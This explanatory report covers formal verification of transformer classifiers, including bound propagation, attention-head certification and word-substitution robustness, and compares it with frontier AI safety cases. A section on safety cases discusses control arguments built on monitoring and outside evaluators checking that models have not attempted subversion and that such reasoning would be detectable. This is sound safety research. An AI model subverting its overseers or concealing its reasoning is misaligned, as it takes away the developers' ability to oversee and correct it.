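# What has been formally verified about transformer language models, and how it compares with the hazards in frontier safety cases

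## What a formal guarantee about a language model says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers have long applied it to hardware, security protocols and distributed software. Researchers later adapted it to neural networks (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023, *When to Trust AI*) and then to transformers, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and most other current language models. They have proved that a classifier gives a text the same label after certain changes to it, that generated text follows a grammar, and that the probability of a bad response to a given prompt is at most a certain value.

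The companies that build the most capable models worry instead that a model might raise a person's chance of causing serious harm (misuse uplift), take harmful actions while it operates other software, or give its overseers systematically false impressions. Developers have begun to address such hazards in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Whether the proofs can support those arguments depends on what they prove, which is easiest to see from how a language model computes.

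### How a transformer computes

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. It represents each token by an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it looks up in a table. The order of the tokens also matters, so the model includes information about their positions in its calculations.

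The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, the model multiplies the current vector by three matrices of learned numbers to get three new vectors, called the query, key and value. To update a position, the model compares that position's query with the keys of all the positions it is allowed to draw from, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values to the position's vector. In "the nurse lost her keys", the vector for "her" can pick up information from "nurse". The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector.

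After the last layer, one more matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores s into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

If there were only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The learned numbers in all these matrices and tables are the model's weights. Once training has fixed them, the model computes probabilities from text by ordinary arithmetic, with no randomness. Software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

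Much of the early work on verifying transformers dealt with classifiers built on encoder-only models, a simpler case than text generation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes encoder-only models such as BERT, which learn to predict hidden words from the context on both sides, from decoder-only models such as the GPT series, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. A sentiment classifier built on an encoder reads a finished text once and produces two scores, one for "positive" and one for "negative". The chatbots and agents that companies deploy mostly use generative decoder-only models. A 200-token reply from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of roughly 10^940 possible replies, and each token affects all later ones.

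Larger models are also harder to verify. Huang and colleagues expected verification methods that take a model's weights as input to work badly on large language models, which commonly have more than 10 billion weights, and urged researchers towards black-box methods. A theorem about an encoder classifier therefore does not apply to a chatbot merely because both are transformers.

### Specifications and certificates

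A specification is an exact statement of which inputs are covered and what must be true of their outputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang write it as a precondition on the input and a postcondition that the network's output must satisfy whenever the input meets the precondition. The property researchers have studied most is local robustness. For an input x with correct label y and a distance ε, local robustness requires that the network give y the highest score on every input within distance ε of x. A certificate is the result of a procedure that establishes that a particular model or system satisfies a specification.

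A toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang is small enough to verify by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and the function σ replaces negative numbers by zero:

- z1 = σ(x1 + x2) and z2 = σ(x1 − x2)
- z3 = σ(z1 + 3·z2), which is also the first output, y1

Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the specification requires that y1 never exceed 7. One way to check this is to compute limits layer by layer. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 2, and y1 lies between 0 and 2 + 3·2 = 8. Because 8 is greater than 7, this method cannot confirm the specification. The specification is still true, since the maximum of y1 is 6, at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. The computed limit is higher because it combines z1 = 2 with z2 = 2, which would require x1 = 2, outside the permitted range.

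This layer-by-layer method is sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it does not. If the requirement had been "never exceed 9", its limit of 8 would have been a valid proof. The method is not complete, because it cannot prove every property that holds. When it fails to produce a certificate, the property may be false, or the limits may be too loose.

Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that complete verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so in the worst case every known algorithm becomes impractically slow as networks grow. In their comparison, complete methods scaled to networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, while some incomplete methods scaled to networks for ImageNet, whose images are far larger. Soundness is essential for either kind of method, because an unsound method can certify a property that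 the network doesn't have.

### Certainty, probability and samples

Guarantees also differ in how chance enters them, and the literature uses the words loosely.

A deterministic guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every permitted input. For the toy network, the property is that the output never exceeds 6.

A probabilistic guarantee is a proved bound on the probability of a random event. Suppose that, for one prompt, a model's final layer gives the token "No" a probability of 0.003. If the software samples from those probabilities unaltered, the chance that the reply opens with "No" is exactly 0.003, which meets a specification that it be at most 0.01.

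A statistical guarantee is a bound inferred from samples at a stated confidence. If someone draws 1,000 independent replies to a prompt and finds no bad one, then with 95% confidence the probability of a bad reply is below 0.3%. If it were higher, 1,000 replies with no bad one would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound applies only to the prompt, or mix of prompts, that was sampled, so it doesn't cover a user who searches for a worse prompt.

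Li and colleagues use "probabilistic verification" for a procedure that has a probability of, say, at least 99.9% of refusing to certify an input that is not robust. This report calls that a statistical guarantee, because the procedure can still certify such an input by chance. The distinction matters because a figure such as 99.9% might describe how often the model behaves well or how often the test of the model is right.

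### Five questions about any result

A formal guarantee about a sentiment classifier might state that a review's label cannot change if one word is replaced by a listed synonym. For the review "The film was slow but moving", the list might offer one synonym for "film", two for "slow" and three for "moving", so a single replacement can produce six new texts. If the classifier labels the original and all six "positive", the guarantee is proved for that review.

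What the proof establishes depends on the answers to five questions. The first concerns the wrapper, the ordinary software that filters a model's inputs or restricts its outputs.

| Question | Answer for the synonym claim |
|---|---|
| What object does the result cover: the weights, or the weights plus a wrapper? | The weights of one classifier, with the program that cuts its text into tokens |
| Which inputs? | One review and its six rewordings |
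| What property? | The label is the same each time |
| With what certainty? | Deterministic |
| On what assumptions? | The deployed classifier has the same weights and does the same arithmetic as the tested one |

The second answer excludes every other review, as well as this one with two words replaced. The third doesn't establish that "positive" is the right label, since a classifier that called every text positive would also pass. The proof also doesn't show that the listed words are real synonyms. If one of them reverses the meaning of the sentence, the certificate remains valid, but it proves that the classifier mislabels either the original review or the changed one.

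Huang and colleagues describe this last kind of gap as the difference between verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that the system meets its users' needs. A proof can provide only verification.

Small changes to the specification can also make a claim much harder to prove. If the specification allows any number of replacements in the same review, there are 24 texts to check, which is still trivial. A review with twenty replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible texts. That is too many to check one by one, so a verifier has to analyze whole sets of inputs at once.

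Verifying what a language model writes is different from verifying the model itself. Language models can write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, and they can write proofs of mathematical theorems. A proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, can check these proofs. If a model writes a sorting routine and a checked proof that the routine sorts every list, the guarantee covers that routine. The proof doesn't involve the model's weights, so the model may still produce a faulty routine on the next request.

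This is why the method works even with an untrusted model. If a wrapper releases only programs whose proofs pass the checker, every released program meets its specification. This guarantee covers the model and wrapper together, and it holds because of the wrapper's check.

### Safety cases

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to answer a much broader question than any in the table. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a main claim at the top, arguments below it that divide the claim into smaller ones, and evidence at the bottom.

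Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add the scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds. They illustrate all the parts with an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective in this example is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10^-7 per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities needed to cause such an event, and the evidence includes capability tests, expert consultation and reports from red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case with this structure would be sufficient.

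Observation alone could not support a number that small. By the same reasoning as with the 1,000 clean replies, a developer would need about 30 million incident-free years of operation to show it with 95% confidence. The argument has to carry most of the weight, and the kind of argument matters. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four:

- Inability: the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A red team devises "proxy tasks" that a dangerous system ought to manage, and shows that the model fails them even after further training on them.
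- Control: the system could not cause the outcome given the measures around it, such as monitoring or restricted internet access.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the outcome but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers judge the system safe, and they are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models grow more capable. A formal certificate would be one piece of evidence in a safety case, and it would support some arguments better than others. If a control argument relies on a filter that blocks certain commands, a proof that the filter always blocks them supports the argument directly. Trustworthiness arguments are vulnerable to what Clymer and colleagues call black swans, rare inputs that testing misses but that occur in deployment. A proof over a set of inputs rules these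 out within that set, which sampling cannot do. A proof helps less with inability arguments, because their weak point is whether the red team thought of the right tasks, which is a judgment about the world outside the model.

Few people expect the top claim of a safety case to be formally proved. Anthropic has said that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible, and it describes the ideal conclusion of a safety case as a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

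Buhl and colleagues acknowledge criticism that safety cases give false assurance, and say there is little empirical evidence that they work. Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", partly because safety arguments tend to leave out threats and reviewers then fail to notice the omissions.

### What developers now ask of a safety case

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, hold that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader's scores adjust its weights. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.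 The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, reports that safety cases must cover the training itself, the containment of the model in isolated computing environments, and live monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each hold a veto. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and there must be a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem undermines it.

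These requirements concern evidence and procedure, and none of them calls for proof. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thought the list was well ahead of existing practice but doubted that completing all of it would make a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems.

By November OpenAI had widened its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and from there to release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI's leaders proposed that all developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They did not specify who would enforce this.

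OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is about past events, so investigators can look for counterexamples in the records. The fourth also covers situations that have not yet arisen. To prove it formally, someone would first have to define subversion and specify exactly which situations the claim covers.

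## Bounding a transformer's output under small changes to its embeddings

A transformer classifier receives a text as a list of embeddings. A small shift in one of these vectors changes the classifier's scores a little, and a large enough shift changes the label. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced an algorithm that can prove no shift below a certain size will change the label. To their knowledge, it was the first verifier for transformers, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

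### The robustness problem

Take a text that the classifier labels correctly, and let x0 stand for its embeddings. The embeddings at one or more chosen positions may each move by up to ε, while the others stay fixed. For an altered input x, the margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The worst case is

δ(ε) = min m(x), over every permitted x

If δ(ε) is positive, no permitted change alters the label. Computing δ(ε) exactly is NP-hard, so a verifier computes a lower bound instead. A positive lower bound is a certificate that the label cannot change, but a negative one is inconclusive because δ(ε) itself may still be positive. The verifier repeats the calculation for different values of ε to find the certified radius, the largest ε for which the proof succeeds.

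The size of a radius depends on the measure of distance. If only two numbers in an embedding change, by 0.3 and −0.4, the ℓ2 distance is 0.5 (the length of a straight line between the old and new embeddings), the ℓ1 distance is 0.7 (the sum of the changes' absolute values) and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 (the largest absolute value).

Almost none of the vectors around a word's embedding belong to a word, so a certificate that covers them applies mostly to inputs no user could type. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use the same kind of region in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, and concede that it may contain few practically meaningful words. The region is convenient because it is continuous, which lets a verifier treat infinitely many inputs together.

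### From intervals to linear bounds

The simplest way to bound the output is interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method that gave the toy network in the previous section a limit of 8 instead of 6. It is fast enough that researchers also use it in training, to make classifiers robust to synonym swaps. Its weakness is that intervals don't capture how one number depends on another.

Linear bound propagation keeps part of this information by bounding each number above and below with linear functions of the input. In the toy network, z1 = σ(x1 + x2) and z2 = σ(x1 − x2), where σ replaces negative numbers by zero. The function σ has a bend in it, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. For t between −2 and 2, σ(t) never rises above t/2 + 1. It follows that

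- z1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1
- z2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1
- y1 = z1 + 3·z2 ≤ 2·x1 − x2 + 4

With both inputs between −1 and 1, the last expression is at most 7. Linear bounds therefore prove the specification that y1 never exceeds 7, which intervals could not do. The bound improves because x2 raises one of the two terms and lowers the other, so its effects partly cancel.

Suppose one embedding can move anywhere within ℓ2 distance ε of its original value x0, and the verifier has shown that the margin is at least a·x + b for every x in that ball, where a is a vector of coefficients. The lowest value of this bound over the ball is a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the ℓ2 length of a. If that value is positive, the verifier certifies the label.

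### Through an attention layer

Queries, keys and values are linear functions of the vectors that enter a layer, so linear bounds pass through these first multiplications without becoming looser. The attention score is harder to bound because it multiplies a query by a key, and both can change when the input changes, whereas each product in a feed-forward layer has a fixed weight as one factor.

Shi and colleagues bound each product xy between two planes, which are linear functions of x and y. If x is at least l and y is at least m, then (x − l)(y − m) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a plane that lies below xy. A similar inequality, with the upper limit of y, gives a plane above it. For x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 2, the planes are

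−y ≤ xy ≤ 2x − y + 2

At the centre of this region, where x = 0 and y = 1, the true product is 0 while the planes give −1 and 1. If both intervals are halved, to −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1.5, the planes give −0.25 and 0.25 at the same point, a quarter of the earlier error. In general, the error at the centre is half the width of one interval times half the width of the other. The error is therefore small for small changes to the input, but it grows steeply as the intervals widen.

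Each score is the sum of many of these products. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small, queries and keys have 64 numbers each. If the intervals extend 0.1 either side of their centres, each product contributes an error of 0.01, so the sum has an error of 0.64. The usual division by 8, the square root of 64, reduces this to 0.08.

The model then applies the exponential function to each score. The exponential curve bends upwards, so a straight line joining two points on it lies above the curve between them, and a tangent lies below. If a score can range from −1 to 1, the line joining the curve's points at −1 and 1 has a height of about 1.54 at a score of 0, where the true value is 1.

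The model then normalizes the exponentials by dividing each one by their sum. Suppose a position attends to two tokens, one with a score between 0 and 1 and the other with a score fixed at 0. The first token's exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, and the sum lies between 2 and 3.72. Dividing the first interval by the second puts the first token's attention weight between 0.27 and 1.36. The true range is 0.50 to 0.73, and no weight can exceed 1. The upper bound is too high because interval division combines the largest numerator with the smallest denominator, which can't occur together because the numerator is part of the denominator.

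With linear bounds, the verifier rewrites division as multiplication by a reciprocal, bounds the reciprocal with straight lines, and applies the product planes again. In this example, the upper limit on the weight falls from 1.36 to about 1.13, still far above 0.73.

The model then multiplies each attention weight by a value and adds up the results. Both factors may vary, so the verifier uses the planes a third time. The feed-forward part that follows needs only straight-line bounds like those for σ.

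These errors compound because each layer passes its widened range to the next. In the example above, xy lies between −2 and 2, but a verifier that computes its range from the two planes gets −2 to 4. That interval extends 3 either side of its centre instead of 2. If a later layer multiplies two such quantities together, the error at the centre is 3 × 3 = 9, whereas exact ranges would have given 2 × 2 = 4.

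Longer texts also take more computation to verify. A verifier can carry linear bounds forward from the input, or start from a value in a later layer and substitute backward, layer by layer, to the input. Backward substitution gives tighter bounds, but because every attention output depends on every position, the amount to store grows with the square of the text's length. Shi and colleagues work forward through attention and backward elsewhere. On small Yelp classifiers, this took about 24 seconds, compared with 141 for the fully backward method, and the average certified ℓ1 radius was almost identical (3.729 compared with 3.737). The fully forward method took 13 seconds, but its average radius was only 2.173.

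Running an ordinary transformer takes milliseconds, as Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) note in *Faith*. Verification is slower, partly because it computes a lower and an upper bound for each number, and the sign of each weight determines which of the previous layer's bounds to use. In their measurements, multiplying two varying quantities took around 45% of the verification time. They made verification 2.1 to 3.4 times faster by reorganizing these calculations for graphics processors, but this did not tighten the bounds.

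### What the first verifier could certify

Shi and colleagues trained classifiers with one, two and three layers to label reviews as positive or negative. The table gives their results on Yelp reviews when one word's embedding may change, with the change measured in ℓ2 distance. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. The true safe radius cannot exceed this distance.

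| Layers | Accuracy | Average certified radius, intervals | Average certified radius, linear bounds | Average distance to nearest label-changing word | Linear radius as share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 48% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 14% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 7% |

Adding layers hardly changes the accuracy or the distance to a label-changing word, but it shrinks the certified radius nearly sevenfold. This suggests that most of the shrinkage comes from the verifier. The model could account for some of it, because a vector that is not a word might change the label at a much shorter distance than any word does. With interval bounds, the radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer and is useless by the third.

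On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains film-review sentences, the corresponding shares were 69%, 50% and 29%. When the embeddings of two words could change at once, the average radius on shorter Yelp sentences was 0.290 for one layer and 0.035 for three. All of these averages come from ten correctly classified test sentences per setting, so they are only a rough guide to other texts.

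The bounds carry information about the classifier. A small certified radius at a word should mean that the label depends heavily on that word. In 100 treebank sentences, the words with the smallest radii relative to the length of their embeddings had stronger human-rated sentiment than the words a standard gradient method selected.

These results are limited in two ways that matter when comparing them with a deployed model. Layer normalization in ordinary transformers rescales each vector according to the variance of its entries, but Shi and colleagues removed this rescaling from their classifiers to get tighter bounds. They found the accuracy comparable. They also left out large pretrained models such as BERT, which they judged too hard to bound tightly with the techniques of the time.

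### Tighter bounds since 2020

Some later researchers replaced the pairs of linear bounds with zonotopes, which use shared symbolic variables to capture the relationships between a network's values (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*). Suppose e1 and e2 each lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Their sum is 2·e1, which lies between −2 and 2, whereas intervals would give −4 to 4. Products still introduce error. If x = e1 and y = 1 + e2, then xy = e1 + e1·e2, and the simplest approach is to replace e1·e2 with a new symbol between −1 and 1. When e1 and e2 are both 0, xy is 0, but this approximation permits any value from −1 to 1, the same error as the planes. Bonaert and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, introduced the multi-norm zonotope, a variant that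 Liu and colleagues describe as part of an effort to make transformer certification faster and more precise.

Other work focused on the softmax, the combination of exponentials and division that produces attention weights. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei et al., 2023) derives convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds for it. The two-token example shows why treating the softmax as one operation can help. The weight e^s/(e^s + 1) equals 1/(1 + e^(−s)), in which s occurs only once, so this formula gives the exact range of 0.50 to 0.73 for s between 0 and 1.

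Liu and colleagues revisited the bounds on products. Their verifier, BuFFeT, makes use of the fact that the 2020 planes are only one of two natural choices. For x between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 2, the older upper plane is 2x − y + 2. It is exact wherever x = −1 or y = 2, but at the opposite corner, x = 1 and y = 0, it gives 4 when the true product is 0. The other upper plane, y, is exact at that corner but 4 too high at x = −1, y = 2.

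Taking the lower of the two planes at every point would give a better bound, but the result has a crease in it, and carrying both pieces through many operations would multiply the work exponentially. BuFFeT instead uses a weighted average of the two, which is again a plane:

(1 − α)·(2x − y + 2) + α·y, with α between 0 and 1

Setting α = 0 gives the 2020 plane, α = 1 gives the other plane, and every value in between is sound. Setting α to one half gives x + 1, whose largest error is 2. In the two-token example, switching planes for the division lowers the upper bound on the attention weight from 1.13 to about 0.9.

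One version of BuFFeT, r-BuFFeT, uses a simple rule to pick one of the two planes for each product. The other, o-BuFFeT, uses neural network training methods to adjust all the values of α together, and stops as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive.

Liu and colleagues ran 140 tasks on each of ten sentiment classifiers. Eight had one, two, three or six layers, again with normalization that omits the variance. The other two were four-layer versions of TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT. In each task, one word's embedding could move by up to a set ℓ1 distance. The 2020 verifier was the baseline.

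With one layer, the new method was little better than the old one. With six layers, o-BuFFeT certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the old method's, and r-BuFFeT up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. But the simple rule sometimes produced a smaller radius than the baseline on TinyBERT and on the six-layer Yelp classifier, and o-BuFFeT did worse on one task.

The larger radii also take longer to compute. On the six-layer treebank classifier, the baseline took 11 seconds on average to find a radius, r-BuFFeT took 13 seconds, and o-BuFFeT took 974 seconds (about 16 minutes). On TinyBERT, o-BuFFeT took three to five minutes.

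Liu and colleagues measure success by improvement over the baseline, which doesn't show how far the new radii are from the true ones. Earlier results suggest the gap is still wide. On the three-layer Yelp classifier of 2020, the average certified ℓ1 radius was only 2% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word, so a radius 3.6 times as large would still be less than 10% of that distance.

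### How hard a single attention head is

To distinguish a fragile model from a weak verifier, Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied a single attention head, the smallest part of a transformer in which the problem occurs. Each attention layer contains several heads, which do the same calculation with different weights. Ataei asks how far one head's output can move in a chosen direction when each of its input vectors can vary within a given region.

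Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if the query varies together with a key. The difficulty comes from the product of query and key, not from the softmax. If the values are fixed and the scores may range freely within intervals, finding the worst case requires little more than sorting.

Suppose each coordinate of the query and the key can move up or down by at most a fixed amount. If the key is held constant, the score is a linear function of the query, so it reaches its maximum with every query coordinate at one end of its range. The same is true of the key when the query is held constant. Finding the maximum means choosing "up" or "down" for every coordinate, and with 64 coordinates in each vector there are 2^128 combinations. Ataei shows that a head's weights can encode the maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups with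 as many links as possible between them. A fast method for finding the exact maximum for any attention head would therefore also solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard.

Approximating the bound is also hard. Ataei considers heads whose score can vary over a range of between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always give an upper bound for these heads that is within 1/200 of the output's full range. This is a worst-case result, and particular heads in a trained model may be much easier to bound. It applies to box-shaped regions. For balls, the problem is easy when there are two tokens and the values are fixed, and Ataei leaves open the case of balls with more keys.

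The problem also becomes easy when the query is fixed. Write s_j for the score of token j and h_j for its value in the chosen direction. The head's output is

Σ_j e^(s_j)·h_j / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The softmax-weighted average of the values h_j, with scores s_j, exceeds a number λ exactly when Σ_j e^(s_j)·(h_j − λ) is positive. With a fixed query, each term in that sum depends on only one token, so one can maximize the terms separately and then search for the λ at which the sum of the maxima is zero. On GPT-2 small, this method took a median of 0.13 seconds per case and also produced an input that attains the worst case.

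Lists of candidate words are also easy to handle. Ten tokens with five candidates each give nearly 10 million texts, but solving a fixed-query problem for each of the query's five candidates takes only a few hundred scores. This shortcut works for one head that takes the candidates directly as input. In a deeper layer, each vector mixes information from several words, so the candidate vectors no longer vary independently.

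When the query varies, Ataei builds a certificate with conic programming, an extension of linear programming that permits certain curved constraints. The program treats each product of varying quantities as an unknown and collects these unknowns in a single matrix. A condition on the whole matrix limits which values the products can take together. Product planes bound each multiplication separately, so they do not impose this joint limit.

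Ataei compared this certificate with CROWN, the linear method from which Shi and colleagues developed theirs, and with α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of its lines much as o-BuFFeT tunes its planes. The comparison covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts, with each head reading five tokens. Every token, including the query, could move by the stated fraction of its length. The table shows how far the median bound exceeded the worst output that a search found, as a percentage of the output's range.

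| Permitted change | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The median ratio between CROWN's excess and the certificate's grew from 7.8 at the smallest change to 22 at the largest. With a fixed query, where Ataei could compare against the exact worst case, the median ratio was between 4.4 and 4.7. The certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons. It was also far slower, taking a median of 22 seconds for a varying query, against 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN. Its running time grows quickly with context length, reaching a median of more than six minutes for a head that reads thirteen tokens.

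Tuning cannot remove all of the looseness in linear bounds. In the product example, an upper plane must be at least 2 where x = 1 and y = 2, and at least 0 where x = −1 and y = 0. It must therefore be at least 1 halfway between those corners, where the true product is 0. BuFFeT's average equals 1 at that point for every α. Ataei proves a general version of this argument for methods that bound one operation at a time. The errors of these methods add up across operations, even when no single input could make all the errors large together.

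Layer normalization is an extreme case. When a 768-number vector can move within a ball, bounding each coordinate separately overestimates the second-order term of its variance (the part that grows with the square of the change) by a factor of 767. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' decision to remove the variance. Ataei also subtracted the linear approximation of a whole GPT-2 block (attention and feed-forward parts) from the block and examined the remainder. The theory predicted that linear bounds would overestimate this remainder by a median factor of 140. For the smallest changes tested, CROWN's actual overestimate was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted one.

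The certificate limits how far one head's output can move in one direction, given a limit on how far its inputs move. It does not verify GPT-2 as a whole. Verifying anything about the model's next token would require chaining such limits through all twelve blocks, including the feed-forward parts and normalizations between the heads. Ataei lists this as future work.

### How large the verified models are

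In these studies, the largest transformers with a useful bound from embeddings to final scores are those of Liu and colleagues. From the dimensions they give, the six-layer classifiers have about 9 million weights in their layers, excluding the embedding table. TinyBERT has fewer layers and smaller embeddings, but people use it in practice. The large language models that Huang and colleagues had in mind are over a thousand times as large. The verified models are also all classifiers. For a generated reply, bounding the margin at one token settles only a small part of the question, and methods that search over possible outputs address it differently.

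The word "useful" matters in that comparison because a verifier can finish running on a large network and still certify almost nothing. For example, interval bounds ran easily on the three-layer classifiers from 2020 but certified a radius of less than one billionth.

Verifiers have been run on much larger image networks, ones without attention. Singh and colleagues ran a linear-bound analysis on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons (the individual values a network computes), by working out in advance the parts of the calculation that depend only on the network's design. Faster software of this kind could make it practical to analyze larger transformers, but it would not tighten the bounds, since Singh and colleagues prove that their program computes the same bounds as the slower version.

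### Rounding errors

Even that last proof holds only "in exact arithmetic", but computers store each number to a limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A transformer performs millions of such additions, and different hardware may do them in different orders.

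Rounding can invalidate a certificate in two places. The first is the calculation of the bound. In a preliminary run, Ataei found that the optimization software returned an "upper bound" that was too low in 230 of 60,154 cases, falling up to 0.00066 below a value the problem could reach. Accepting those bounds would have produced false certificates. Ataei's final method corrects the software's answer and adds an explicit allowance for rounding in that correction.

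The second is the model itself. Shi, Liu, Ataei and their colleagues all define the transformer, or the attention head, as a function on real numbers, and their proofs are about that function. A deployed classifier rounds its results, so it computes a slightly different function. Ataei's allowance covers rounding in the computation of the bound, but not rounding inside GPT-2 as it runs. If the certified margin is much larger than the accumulated rounding error, the label will still be safe, but a proof about the running software would also need to bound that error.

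In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 0.1 are about 0.000000007 apart. That is ten times the radius that interval bounds certified for the three-layer Yelp classifier, one of the weakest certificates, so even the smallest representable change to an embedding entry near 0.1 falls outside the guarantee.

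## Certificates against changed words and added text

Small shifts in an embedding mostly produce inputs that no user could type. When users swap a word, misspell it or add text, the embeddings change by the distance between the old tokens and the new ones. Distance between embeddings is also a poor guide to meaning. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, so embedding methods often place them close together, while two ways of praising a film may lie far apart. Researchers who wanted guarantees about text that people could write therefore began by listing the permitted changes.

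### Lists of substitutes

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word in a text up to eight substitutes. They chose the word's nearest neighbours within a set distance, in a vector space that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. They then used a language model to remove substitutes that made the sentence much less probable. Their specification requires the classifier to give the correct label for every combination of substitutes, including those that change every word.

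The set of permitted texts is finite, but it grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. The IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of 10^31 variants and a maximum of 10^271.

Giving a word and all its substitutes the same embedding would stop swaps from affecting the classifier, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because the substitutes have substitutes of their own. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 words merged into a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". To prevent such chains, they defined each word's list of substitutes relative to the original text and did not let an attacker replace a word twice.

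### Training classifiers to keep the bounds tight

To cover all the variants together, Jia and colleagues drew a box around the embeddings permitted at each position. For each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among the word and its substitutes to the largest. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the three permitted words lay at (0, 0), (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). The box would run from 0 to 1 in both directions, so the proof would also have to cover the point (1, 1), which is far from all three words. The method then uses interval bounds to propagate the boxes through the network to its output.

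On an ordinary network this proves almost nothing, so they trained networks for which it would work. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that is high when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. They reduced a mixture instead:

(1 − κ) · (loss on the original text) + κ · (upper bound on the loss for any text in the boxes)

The second term rewards weights that keep the intervals narrow. Training began with tiny boxes and gradually enlarged them. Starting at full size lowered certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and proved to stay so under every allowed change, by five percentage points. The networks also learned to transform each embedding before the box was drawn, so that the box could fit the substitutes closely. Without that step, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the reviews set aside for tuning.

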